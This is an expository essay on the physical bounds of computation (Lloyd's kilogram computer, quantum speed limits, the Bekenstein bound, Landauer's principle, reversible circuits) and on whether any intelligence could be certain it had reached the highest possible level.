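# The limits of possible intelligence, and whether any civilisation could know it had reached them

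## What would it mean to reach the highest possible intelligence?

The limits of possible intelligence are the bounds that the laws of nature set on how well any physical system can think, whether it is a brain, a computer or something nobody has yet built. Thinking requires matter, energy and information storage, happens at some speed and gives off heat. Physicists have worked out upper bounds on several of these quantities. Anders Sandberg surveyed such bounds in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) and concluded that they restrict the possible forms of intelligent beings, whatever their motives, culture or technology.

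The best possible intelligence, if there is one, might not be able to know that it is the best. Bounds on computing do not settle this by themselves, because a mind might know exactly how fast its hardware runs and still not know whether it could think better by using the same hardware differently.

### Bits, operations and entropy

A bit is the information in one choice between two distinguishable states, such as a switch being on or off. Each further bit doubles the number of states, so ten bits can distinguish 1,024 of them. A system with *W* distinguishable states can hold log₂ *W* bits. An operation is one basic logical step, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. A computer's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, and its memory is the number of bits it can store.

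Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in, given what an observer knows about it from outside, such as its energy and volume. When all those states are equally likely, the entropy is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of states and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. Entropy also sets how many bits a lump of matter can hold, which is log₂ *W*, or *S* divided by *k* ln 2. The atoms of a warm gas have far more possible arrangements than the same atoms in a cold crystal, so the gas has higher entropy and could in principle hold more bits.

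*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, each year. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. The estimate multiplies yearly growth factors of about 1.5 for hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, which gives 11.25, rounded down to ten. A decade at that rate would increase effective compute by ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion. Each of the three factors is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the errors.

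### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many situations, so a program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else scores poorly. Genewein and colleagues are guided by a formal version of this definition, which measures an agent's average performance over all computable tasks and gives more weight to simpler ones.

Not everyone accepts this definition. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that even people who agree that intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. He gives the example of the AI researcher François Chollet, who treats intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new capabilities, given its training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. The two definitions can rank systems differently. One system might play a thousand games superbly after a billion lessons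 in each, while another plays any new game decently after an afternoon. The definition used here may well favour the first, while Chollet's favours the second. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) goes further, rejecting the notion of a universal intelligence and defining intelligence only relative to a physical agent with finite memory, finite computing power and a finite channel to its surroundings.

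Some disputes about measurement don't affect who ranks highest. Ord points out that chess ratings are essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so progress that looks steady in the ratings looks explosive on the basic measure. But taking a logarithm never changes the ranking, so the strongest player is the same on both scales.

Other disputes do matter, such as how to score a machine's performance. If engineers rate a machine by the average time between its mistakes, one that stops making mistakes gets an infinite score, which suggests it has reached a limit. But its share of correct answers has only risen from just over 99 per cent to 100. Ord warns that such a machine has mastered one kind of task, and that other systems might still solve much harder ones with much less computing power.

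"Highest" therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated measure and stated resources. The frontier is the best performance that the laws of nature allow given both. A mind at the frontier would still have limits. Ord writes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn things, would lose games in which the other side starts with too large an advantage, and might face chaotic systems that it could not predict.

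### Matter and technology at their best

In 1991 Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT used the word computronium for a hypothetical programmable material that could model virtually any real object. Alignment Forum's *Computronium* gives the broader sense the word has now, which is the arrangement of a given amount of matter that makes the best possible computing device. Nobody knows what that arrangement would be, and the definition doesn't specify whether "best" means the most operations per second, the most bits or the least energy per step. The physicist Seth Lloyd's limits on what a kilogram of matter can compute likewise set a maximum without showing how to build a device that reaches it.

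Making the best use of a given amount of matter is different from having the most matter. Two scales for ranking civilisations reflect this difference. The Kardashev scale ranks them by how much energy they use, while the physicist John Barrow's inverted scale, described in Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023), ranks them by how small the things are that they can manipulate. A civilisation could rank high on one scale and low on the other. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so a planet of that mass made into computers a trillion times less efficient than computronium would still perform about six trillion times as many operations as one kilogram of computronium. Operations are not the same as intelligence, but the example shows how far having more matter can make up for using it less efficiently. Ord makes a related point about stars. The Sun is one of some 200 billion in the galaxy,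 and a mind with optimal hardware and software around a single star might still fall well short of one that had spread across all of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term technological maturity for the state of a civilisation whose capabilities are close to the maximum feasible. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. He compares the possible capabilities to a large but finite box, and research effort to sand that people pour into it. Where they pour the sand determines which parts of the box fill first, but the whole box will fill if they pour enough.

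Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physical law but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would produce it. Or a civilisation might continue its research and still never develop a technology that it could have developed. The short version in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important basic" and covers every capability that physics allows, which makes it a much stronger claim and easier to refute.

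Progress might also stop short of what physics permits. In the Space.com article *Why haven't we found intelligent alien civilizations?*, the scholar Gelis-Filho suggests that the energy needed for the next decisive experiment rises so steeply that every civilisation eventually cannot supply it. Bostrom's conjecture applies only where development continues, so it is not refuted if such a civilisation gives up, but it is wrong if the civilisation keeps trying for ever and fails.

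In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, the writer Magnus Vinding considers what the world would be like once technologies in key domains, such as computing power, data storage, speed of travel and precision manufacturing, could not be improved further. Vinding calls these "end-state technologies" and futures that have them "optimized futures". Because there may be trade-offs between domains, and some possible improvements may be prohibitively expensive, Vinding requires only that the technologies be optimal in practice.

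Vinding thinks such futures are at least somewhat probable, perhaps more than 10 per cent likely, because agents with almost any goals have reason to want better tools. Information processing could reach its end state within about 250 years if present growth continued and current physics were roughly right. Civilisations could still differ in how much space they occupy, how many perfected machines they have, what they know, which algorithms they run and what they value. Because their algorithms could differ, two civilisations with identical, unimprovable hardware could differ greatly in how well they think.

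### A ceiling, reaching it, and knowing it

People discussing the highest possible intelligence often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a ceiling exists, that someone has reached it, and that someone knows they have reached it.

All three hold for noughts and crosses. Perfect play exists, many people have mastered it, and they can verify that they have because the game is small enough to check completely. Chess also has a best possible strategy, because the game is finite. But a program could play perfectly from every position without its makers having any proof of it, and they would keep looking for improvements that did not exist.

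Intelligence can also have an upper limit that nobody can reach. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter describes a measure that gives every agent a score between zero and one, and a mathematical agent called AIXI that has the highest score. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Real machines can approach its score, but only from below, as Genewein and colleagues also stress.

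Vinding considers the objection that physics may hide potential for progress far beyond what anyone now imagines. He replies that civilisations would presumably find and exhaust that potential too, so there would still be a limit, only a higher one. This is a fair defence of the view that some ceiling exists, but it gives a civilisation no way to tell whether it has exhausted the hidden potential or has yet to notice it.

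A halt in progress is equally poor evidence of having reached the highest possible intelligence, because a civilisation could mistake a lower plateau for the limit. Ord lists several places where growing AI capability could level off, most of them below the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may use a given amount of computing power far less effectively than it could be used. Training data may also lack information that no amount of intelligence can supply.

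### The argument from four conditions

The argument that no intelligence can be certain it has reached the highest possible level has no standard statement. Parts of it appear in work on measuring intelligence, on the limits of technology and on superintelligence, and the version below is a reconstruction from those parts.

The part of this question with the clearest published precedent concerns other beings. *The Alpha Omega Theorem*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, proposes an argument meant to persuade a future superintelligence to treat humans well. Its weak form holds only that there is a nonzero chance that an earlier, well-meaning superintelligence is in charge of the universe, and that even a very powerful newcomer could never completely rule this out. *Why There Is Hope for an Alignment Solution* (2024), by the same author, suggests that a greater mind might already exist as an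 alien, a visitor from the future or a parallel world, or the operator of a simulation in which the newcomer lives. It supports the alien case by noting that the universe is 13.8 billion years old and life on Earth took about 4.5 billion years to get this far, which leaves some 9.3 billion years in which others could have started earlier. The author's purpose requires the earlier mind to be benevolent, but the point about certainty does not, since an indifferent or hostile one would be just as hard to rule out.

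Now take any intelligence that believes it is the highest possible. To be certain, it would need all of the following:

1. *A settled measure of intelligence.* Without one, "higher" has no fixed meaning, and a mind that leads in capability may trail in speed of learning.
2. *Final knowledge of physical law.* The laws determine which arrangements of matter are possible. A mind with incomplete physics may have an incomplete list of the rivals it must beat.
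3. *Proof that no better arrangement exists.* Given the right measure and the right laws, the mind must still show that nothing those laws permit would do better than its own design with the same resources.
4. *Knowledge that no other being is ahead.* Somewhere there may be a mind that is older or larger, or that belongs to what Bostrom calls the cosmic host, the beings whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale.

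The argument adds one premise, that no intelligence can meet all four conditions, and concludes that no intelligence can be certain of its place. A defender needs to show only that one condition is impossible to meet, while a critic must show either that a mind could meet all four or that certainty does not require all four.

A mind that had proved its design unbeatable would still need to know about other beings to tell whether it was the greatest in existence, because such a proof covers only a given quantity of resources. A mind that has made perfect use of a planet can still be less intelligent than one that has made fairly good use of a galaxy. Conversely, a mind that had somehow inspected the whole universe and found no superior would know that it was the greatest in existence, but it would not yet know whether a greater one was possible.

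The conclusion is about certainty, so it allows a mind to be highly confident that it has reached the highest possible intelligence, and to be right.

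## How fast can matter compute, and how much can it remember?

Physics gives the clearest reason to think that a ceiling exists. A given amount of energy can produce only so many distinct physical changes per second, which limits speed, and it has only so many distinguishable states in a given space, which limits memory. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) uses these two facts to calculate that a kilogram of matter filling one litre could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits. The speed limit relies on a theorem of quantum mechanics and an assumption about what counts as an operation. The theorem is secure, but several physicists have shown that the assumption does not hold for every computer.

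### The shortest time for one step

To flip a bit, a computer has to move between two orthogonal quantum states, meaning states that a measurement could tell apart with certainty. In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm found that the move takes at least πħ/2Δ*E*, where Δ*E* is the spread of the system's possible energies around their average and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Their result sets no speed limit for a computer with a fixed average energy, because a tiny chance of having an enormous energy can make the spread enormous while the average stays modest.

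Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), closed this gap by proving a limit that depends only on the average energy. Their proof is short. An isolated quantum system is in general in a superposition of states with definite energies *E*₀, *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. Let *p*ₙ be the probability that a measurement would find the energy *E*ₙ, and count energies from the lowest one the system can have, so that none is negative. The average energy is then *E* = Σ *p*ₙ*E*ₙ. As time passes, each component turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time *t* is

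*A*(*t*) = Σ *p*ₙ e^(−*iE*ₙ*t*/ħ)

This overlap begins at 1 and reaches 0 when the two states are orthogonal. Its real part is Σ *p*ₙ cos(*E*ₙ*t*/ħ) and its imaginary part is −Σ *p*ₙ sin(*E*ₙ*t*/ħ). For every *x* that is not negative,

cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*)

Setting *x* = *E*ₙ*t*/ħ, multiplying by *p*ₙ and adding up over all the energies gives

Re *A* ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/πħ + (2/π) Im *A*

When the states are orthogonal, the real and imaginary parts are both zero. What remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/πħ, or

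*t* ≥ πħ/2*E*

A system with average energy *E* can therefore make at most 2*E*/πħ such moves per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule.

This limit is reached by a very simple system, an equal superposition of a state with zero energy and a state with energy 2*E*, which has average energy *E*. After a time πħ/2*E*, the second component has turned through half a circle, which reverses its sign and makes the whole state orthogonal to the original. After the same time again, the system is back where it started. Margolus and Levitin also showed that a system passing through a long series of different states, instead of swinging between two, can go only half as fast, at about 3 × 10³³ operations per second per joule. Lloyd uses the faster rate because flipping a bit needs only two states, and notes that more complicated operations run at half that rate.

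Sönnerborn (2025), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, proved that a system can reach the limit only if its state combines the lowest energy level with a single higher one. The theorem also assumes that the forces on the system do not change with time, and Sönnerborn points out that it has no standard extension to forces that do. It therefore covers a computer driven by outside pulses only if the source of the pulses and its energy are counted as part of the computer. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) stresses that a useful computer needs far more structure than a device that merely runs through orthogonal states, so a speed limit does not show that any computer can reach that speed.

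Some hardware already runs close to the speed limit set by the small amount of energy it puts into each step. In *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, Ishida and Hasegawa (2025) applied the theorem in reverse, inferring a minimum energy from a measured time, to an IBM quantum processor accessible to them only through the cloud. They ran the same bit-flipping gate up to 500,000 times in a row, timed the whole job, and worked out that one flip took 32 nanoseconds. A flip that fast needs at least 5.2 × 10⁻²⁷ joules. Typical driving energies in processors of this type are between 3.3 × 10⁻²⁷ and 3.3 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, which suggests that the gates run near the limit.

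### The speed of one kilogram

A kilogram of matter has an energy of about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by *E* = *mc*². Putting that into 2*E*/πħ gives Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The calculation assumes that all of this energy is available for logic. In an ordinary computer, nearly all of it is in the mass of the particles and does no computing.

Dividing a machine's work among many parts does not raise its maximum total speed. The maximum rate is proportional to energy, so each of *N* equal parts gets 1/*N* of the energy and runs at 1/*N* of the speed. A single logic gate with all the energy could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A million gates sharing it equally could each perform 5.4 × 10⁴⁴, for the same total. Splitting the machine would raise the total if the maximum rate grew more slowly than energy, for example as its square root.

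How energy is divided among the gates still affects which tasks suit the machine. Some calculations break into pieces that many gates can handle at once, while in others each step needs the result of the previous one. In Lloyd's litre-sized computer, each bit can flip about 10¹⁹ times per second, and light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine. A bit could therefore flip roughly ten billion times before a signal arrived from the far side, so the machine suits work that its parts can do mostly on their own.

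Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. *Bremermann's limit in cGh-physics* (2009) gives it as *Mc*²/*h* bits per second, where *M* is the mass of the processor and *h* is Planck's constant, or about 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram. This is exactly a quarter of Lloyd's rate. Their closeness is weaker evidence than it looks, because any rate that depends only on energy and Planck's constant must be some number times *E*/*h*. Bremermann used his limit to show how little brute force can achieve. A processor with the mass of the Earth could handle about 10⁷⁵ bits per second, far too few to search the roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ possible patterns of a 100 by 100 grid of black or white squares.

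Critics objected mainly to how Bremermann derived the limit, which relied on the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd reports that they accused him of misinterpreting this relation. They also faulted him for neglecting cases in which several states share the same energy. Margolus and Levitin add that earlier limits of this kind concerned how fast a system can communicate bits, not how fast it can pass through distinct states. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) calls Bremermann's treatment "largely disputed". A more recent review, *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026), distinguishes speed limits, which concern the minimum time a change can take, from uncertainty relations, which concern the quantities that are incompatible in measurement.

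Another objection comes from gravity. *Bremermann's limit in cGh-physics* argues that no processor, whatever its mass, could exceed about 10⁴³ bits per second, because no step could be shorter than the Planck time, the shortest interval with a clear meaning in present physics. That seems right for a single chain of steps, but it is hard to see why it should apply to a machine whose parts work in parallel. Lloyd's computer gets its total speed from about 10³¹ bits, each flipping far fewer than 10⁴³ times per second.

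### Whether every operation needs a new state

The theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. This limits computing speed only if we assume that every operation takes the computer to such a state. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that a quantum computer does not have to work this way.

Jordan starts from a design by the physicist Richard Feynman, in which one group of quantum bits holds the data and another serves as a clock. The clock's possible readings form a line. When the clock moves from one reading to the next, the corresponding gate acts on the data, so a program of *G* gates needs a line about *G* steps long. The same mathematics describes a particle moving along a track. If the clock always had one definite reading, each step would take the machine to a new orthogonal state, as Lloyd assumes.

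But the clock can also be in a superposition of many readings. Jordan gives it a wave about as wide as the whole program. Moving this wave forward by one step barely changes it, just as a mile-long queue looks almost the same after everyone takes one pace. By the end, the machine has performed all *G* gates but has passed through only about three orthogonal states, however large *G* is. The time at which any one gate acts is very uncertain, but the gates still act in the right order because the uncertainties are correlated.

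A wave this wide would start with part of the program already done and finish with part of it undone. Jordan deals with both problems by adding idle gates, which do nothing, at the beginning and end of the line, so the wave has room to start and stop. With twice as many idle gates as real ones at each end, a final measurement gives the completed answer with a probability of at least 88 per cent.

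In this design, the average energy falls as 1/*G*², where *G* is the program's length in gates, while the number of gates per second falls only as 1/*G*. A program ten times as long runs at a tenth of the speed on a hundredth of the energy. The ratio of speed to energy therefore grows without limit as programs get longer, which would be impossible if every operation required a fixed minimum of energy and time. A second version keeps the speed constant while the spread in energy shrinks, but its average energy is no longer close to the minimum.

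This does not show that a kilogram of matter can exceed 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Jordan's computer can use less energy at a given speed, but making it faster at a fixed energy requires strengthening the interactions between its parts without limit. He thinks the universe is unlikely to permit unlimited computing speed. He suggests that a limit would return under the further assumption of either a maximum interaction strength, or a maximum density of bits together with a maximum signal speed. When he wrote, it was an open question whether such a machine could cope with noise and imperfect parts.

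*Complexity Is Simple!* (Cottrell and Montero, 2017) traces the disagreement to the kind of gate involved. Lloyd was interested in classical logic, which turns one definite pattern of bits into another, and two different patterns are always orthogonal. Cottrell and Montero know of no useful speed limit for gates that alter the state only slightly. In one of their examples, a quantum system goes directly from a simple state to an arbitrarily complicated one in the time that the theorem allows for a single flip. An engineer would have to know the complicated state already to build such a system, so it would be of little use as a computer. But the example shows that the number of gates an ordinary circuit would need to produce a state is a poor guide to how quickly a physical system can reach it.

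Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, has since calculated the minimum energy multiplied by time that a system needs to change the average value of a measurable quantity by a given amount. For small changes, this product grows as the square of the change. By his formula, shifting the average by a tenth of the quantity's full range can take less than half a per cent of the product needed to shift it across the whole range. He also proves that no limit proportional to the change can hold for all systems.

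Lloyd's speed limit is therefore best understood as a limit on computers that work through a series of definite, distinguishable states, as all classical computers do. *General Bounds on Holographic Complexity* (2021) calls it a "conjectured constraint" on quantum systems in general, which seems fair.

### How many bits a kilogram can hold

Entropy sets how many bits matter can hold, so a kilogram in one litre can store the most when its entropy is highest. Lloyd notes that calculating this maximum exactly would require complete knowledge of particle physics and quantum gravity, but that a good estimate needs much less. He supposes that all the mass turns into light that fills the litre evenly, at a temperature *T* of about 590 million kelvins. The light's entropy would be 4*E*/3*T*, or 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin. Dividing by *k* ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10³¹ bits.

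The estimate is not very sensitive to the number of kinds of particle or the volume. Other light particles would add to the entropy, but ten thousand times as many kinds would raise the memory only tenfold. The maximum entropy also grows only as the fourth root of the volume, so the same kilogram in ten litres instead of one could hold only about 1.8 times as many bits.

Lloyd assumes that the computer is under complete control and always in exactly one of its possible states, so its memory would not be random. The computer would look like a ball of extremely hot gas to an outside observer who did not know which state it was in.

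### The Bekenstein bound

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit that does not depend on what the memory consists of. In the form given in *Area-Information Trade-Offs in Acceleration Radiation from Atoms Falling into Black Holes* (2026), the entropy of a system with energy *E* inside a sphere of radius *R* satisfies

*S* ≤ 2π*kRE*/ħ*c*

where *c* is the speed of light. Bekenstein reached it by imagining someone dropping a box into a black hole. The box's entropy disappears from view, and the second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the black hole's own entropy must rise by at least as much. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, which grows by an amount that depends on the energy and size of the box. If the box held too much entropy, the law would fail. Although gravity is essential to this argument, the strength of gravity does not appear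 in the result.

For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. That is about 75 billion times the memory Lloyd calculated, so the bound has no practical effect at this size. It becomes important as the computer shrinks, because it falls in proportion to the radius.

The bound also limits communication. A system cannot send out its contents in less time than light takes to cross it, which is 2*R*/*c*. Dividing the bound by this time cancels the radius and gives a maximum rate of π*E*/(ħ ln 2), as *Area-Information Trade-Offs in Acceleration Radiation from Atoms Falling into Black Holes* shows. For one kilogram this is about 4 × 10⁵¹ bits per second, seven times Lloyd's maximum number of operations per second.

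Physicists have found it difficult to say exactly what the bound means. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) points out that the most natural definitions of energy and entropy lead to violations. The physicist Don Page gave the example of a region that is almost certainly empty but has a small probability *p* of containing a particle. Its average energy is proportional to *p*, but its entropy is roughly proportional to *p* ln(1/*p*). As *p* shrinks, the entropy falls more slowly than the energy and eventually exceeds the bound.

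Horacio Casini found definitions that allow a rigorous proof of Bekenstein's bound. He subtracts the entropy that the region would have if it were empty, and replaces radius times energy with a related quantity that takes that form only in special cases. Longo proved another version, which *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) restates. It limits how easily a disturbance can be told apart from empty space, provided the disturbance lies inside the region. *Bekenstein's bound for wave packets* (2026) shows that the corresponding inequality can fail for a wave that extends beyond the edge.

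None of these proofs shows that the bound limits every kind of information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call that reading folklore, and they tested it on a specific case. A sender at rest transmits messages by exciting particles of several species. The receiver is accelerating, so it can access only part of space and detects a warm background of particles that interferes with the signal. Hayden and Wang calculated that the amount of information that could get through stayed within the Bekenstein bound, for both ordinary and quantum bits.

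The bound did not hold for zero-bits, a weaker resource that lets the receiver check whether a quantum message matches a particular candidate without being able to read the whole message. The number of zero-bits that get through grows without limit as the number of particle species increases, however strong the background noise. When Hayden and Wang confined the sender as well as the receiver, the bound held for zero-bits too. A computer that writes and reads its memory within the same box is closer to this second arrangement. Their result therefore gives good reason to distrust the bound as a universal law of information, but little reason to expect that a kilogram could store more ordinary bits than the bound allows.

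### A black hole as a computer

Lloyd also considers compressing the kilogram as far as possible, until it becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Its energy would be unchanged, so it could still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but its memory would fall to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 4.8 petabytes. This is exactly the Bekenstein bound for that radius.

With so few bits sharing the same energy, each one could flip about 10³⁴ times per second. A signal could still travel round the black hole in about the time one flip takes, so every bit could affect every other between one step and the next. The machine would therefore be serial, unlike the litre-sized one, which is parallel. It would suit calculations in which each step depends on all the previous ones.

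A black hole used as a computer would shrink as it gave off radiation, and a one-kilogram hole would last only about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. In that time it could perform about 10³² operations. Lloyd regards this figure as an upper limit because the hole would probably evaporate faster than he assumed. A user would have to encode the problem in the matter that forms the hole, then recover the answer from subtle patterns in the radiation. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they do not yet have, to know whether this is possible even in principle.

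### Why the limits are probably out of reach

Lloyd never claimed that anyone could build these machines. To use all its memory, the litre-sized computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and he compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Someone would have to contain the resulting plasma and control exactly how it moves from one state to the next. Designers of quantum computers instead keep energies and temperatures low so that they can control the parts precisely.

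Errors make matters worse, because a computer that corrects them must discard the erroneous bits, and by Landauer's principle discarding a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The discarded bits must leave through the surface as heat. Lloyd calculates that the machine would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in every ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. The computer would take in and give off energy equal to its own mass about every 0.2 nanoseconds.

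A machine made of ordinary matter avoids the explosion. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and physicists have stored bits on single nuclei and atoms. If every nucleus held one bit, and the usual electrical forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, each bit could take part in about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Lloyd therefore estimates a total of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

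| Form of the kilogram | Operations per second | Bits | Operations per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Radiation filling one litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ |

Ordinary matter falls short of the maximum by a factor of about two million in memory and fifty billion in speed, which fits Lloyd's view that the limit on memory may be easier to approach than the limit on speed. Ordinary matter also lasts longer than the black hole, which performs 10³² operations in its whole existence. The ordinary kilogram would perform that many in about ten nanoseconds.

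Such a machine would still be very hard to build and use. At a trillion bits per second, reading even 10²³ bits one after another would take thousands of years, so the machine would need a vast number of connections working at once.

Jordan's suggestion about density and signal speed can also give a definite number for a solid. Atoms in a solid are about 0.2 nanometres apart, a distance light crosses in about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. If no gate can act on two neighbouring atoms in less time than that, a kilogram with one bit per atom could perform at most about 10⁴³ operations per second, however little energy each operation needs. That is a thousand times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, but less than a ten-millionth of his maximum.

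## What do heat and distance allow a very large computer to do?

A kilogram of matter could in principle perform an enormous number of operations each second, but heat and distance become greater problems as a computer gets larger. Its heat has to leave through its surface, which grows more slowly than its volume, and its signals take longer to cross it. In theory, a computer could avoid most of the heat by working slowly and keeping extra records, but there is no known way to avoid the delay.

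### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 20 °C this is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Lloyd's argument starts from the premise that the laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two states of the memory become one. The difference between them has to remain somewhere else. If it moves to another part of the memory, the computer has only moved the information. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, their entropy rises by at least *k* ln 2, and adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature *T* takes *kT* ln 2 of heat.

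In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation releases this much heat, but Landauer's principle applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output also knows the input. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If the inputs are random, each AND loses about 1.2 bits on average.

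### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing uses only steps that a machine could run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. The gate loses no information, because it leaves the first two bits unchanged and applying it again restores the third. Toffoli gates can perform any logical calculation if they have a supply of bits set to 0 or 1.

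The machine fills up with leftover bits, and erasing them would release the heat it was meant to avoid. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to clear them without releasing that heat. The computer runs the whole calculation while recording every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. This returns every bit to its starting value except the copied answer. The calculation takes about twice as long, and the simplest version needs enough memory to record every step. Sandberg describes a version that needs less memory. For a calculation with *T* steps and *S* bits of memory, the running time stays proportional to *T*, and the memory grows only as *S* times *T*ᵃ, where the designer can make the exponent *a* as small as desired.

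Reversible logic alone doesn't make hardware efficient. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) distinguishes logical reversibility, where each output comes from exactly one input, from thermodynamic reversibility, which concerns the physical process. An ordinary chip that ran only Toffoli gates, which are logically reversible, would still get hot because its circuits waste far more energy than Landauer's principle requires.

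Even ideal hardware would release some heat, because correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right state, which is an erasure. Heat also causes errors, at a rate proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1. For a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is roughly 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at room temperature and about 10⁻⁷⁸⁶ at 4 kelvins. Raising the barrier makes these errors rarer without making a reversible step release more heat, so cold machines could almost eliminate them. Cosmic rays and faulty programs would still cause errors.

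Preparing blank memory also takes energy, because setting *N* random bits to 0 requires *N* erasures. Sandberg adds that a machine may not be able to undo what it has learned from its surroundings, because they will have changed in the meantime. A computer that ignored the outside world could avoid this problem, but intelligence usually involves learning about the world.

Running a computer faster also uses more energy per step. A physical process that runs at a finite rate loses energy to something like friction, and for the most realistic designs the loss per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. But Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that going as slowly as possible is not always best. If errors occur at a steady rate, a slower step has more time to go wrong. The total loss per step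 is then *a*/*t* + *bt*, where *t* is the time per step and *a* and *b* depend on the hardware. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at *t* = √(*a*/*b*).

### Reversible circuits in 2025 and 2026

A silicon chip stores a bit as electric charge. An ordinary circuit charges each wire from a fixed voltage and later discards the charge, losing about *CV*² of energy each time, where *C* is the wire's capacity for charge and *V* is the voltage. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and then recovers the charge. *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (2026) explains that the circuit loses less energy the longer the voltage takes to rise. According to *RENESIS* (2026), the loss falls nearly in proportion to the circuit's speed, so a circuit that runs ten times more slowly loses about a tenth as much energy per step.

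Slowing the circuit saves energy only up to a point. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) states that any departure from gradual charging adds a loss proportional to *CV*², which does not shrink however slowly the circuit runs. Current also leaks through the transistors. The gates produce every signal together with its opposite, so one wire of each pair charges and discharges in every cycle, even when the data have not changed. The supply that provides the changing voltage must also recover energy efficiently, or the savings are lost there.

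Loss (2026) writes in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* that adiabatic silicon recovers only part of its switching energy and still moves thousands of *kT* at each point in the logic at room temperature. Superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance, look more promising. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a reversible design that passes 29/30 of the energy from each clock cycle to the next.

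The most striking measurement is of the energy lost in moving bits, not in performing logic. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) built a ring of 256 superconducting junctions, cooled to 4.2 kelvins, around which each bit travelled as a small whirl of current. They measured the current and voltage that kept the bits moving and calculated the energy lost at each junction. This was below *kT* ln 2 as long as a lap took at least 0.7 nanoseconds, a maximum of about 1.4 billion laps per second. The result does not contradict Landauer, because the ring erased nothing. A bit passes 256 junctions in each lap, so the total energy lost per lap can still be far above the limit.

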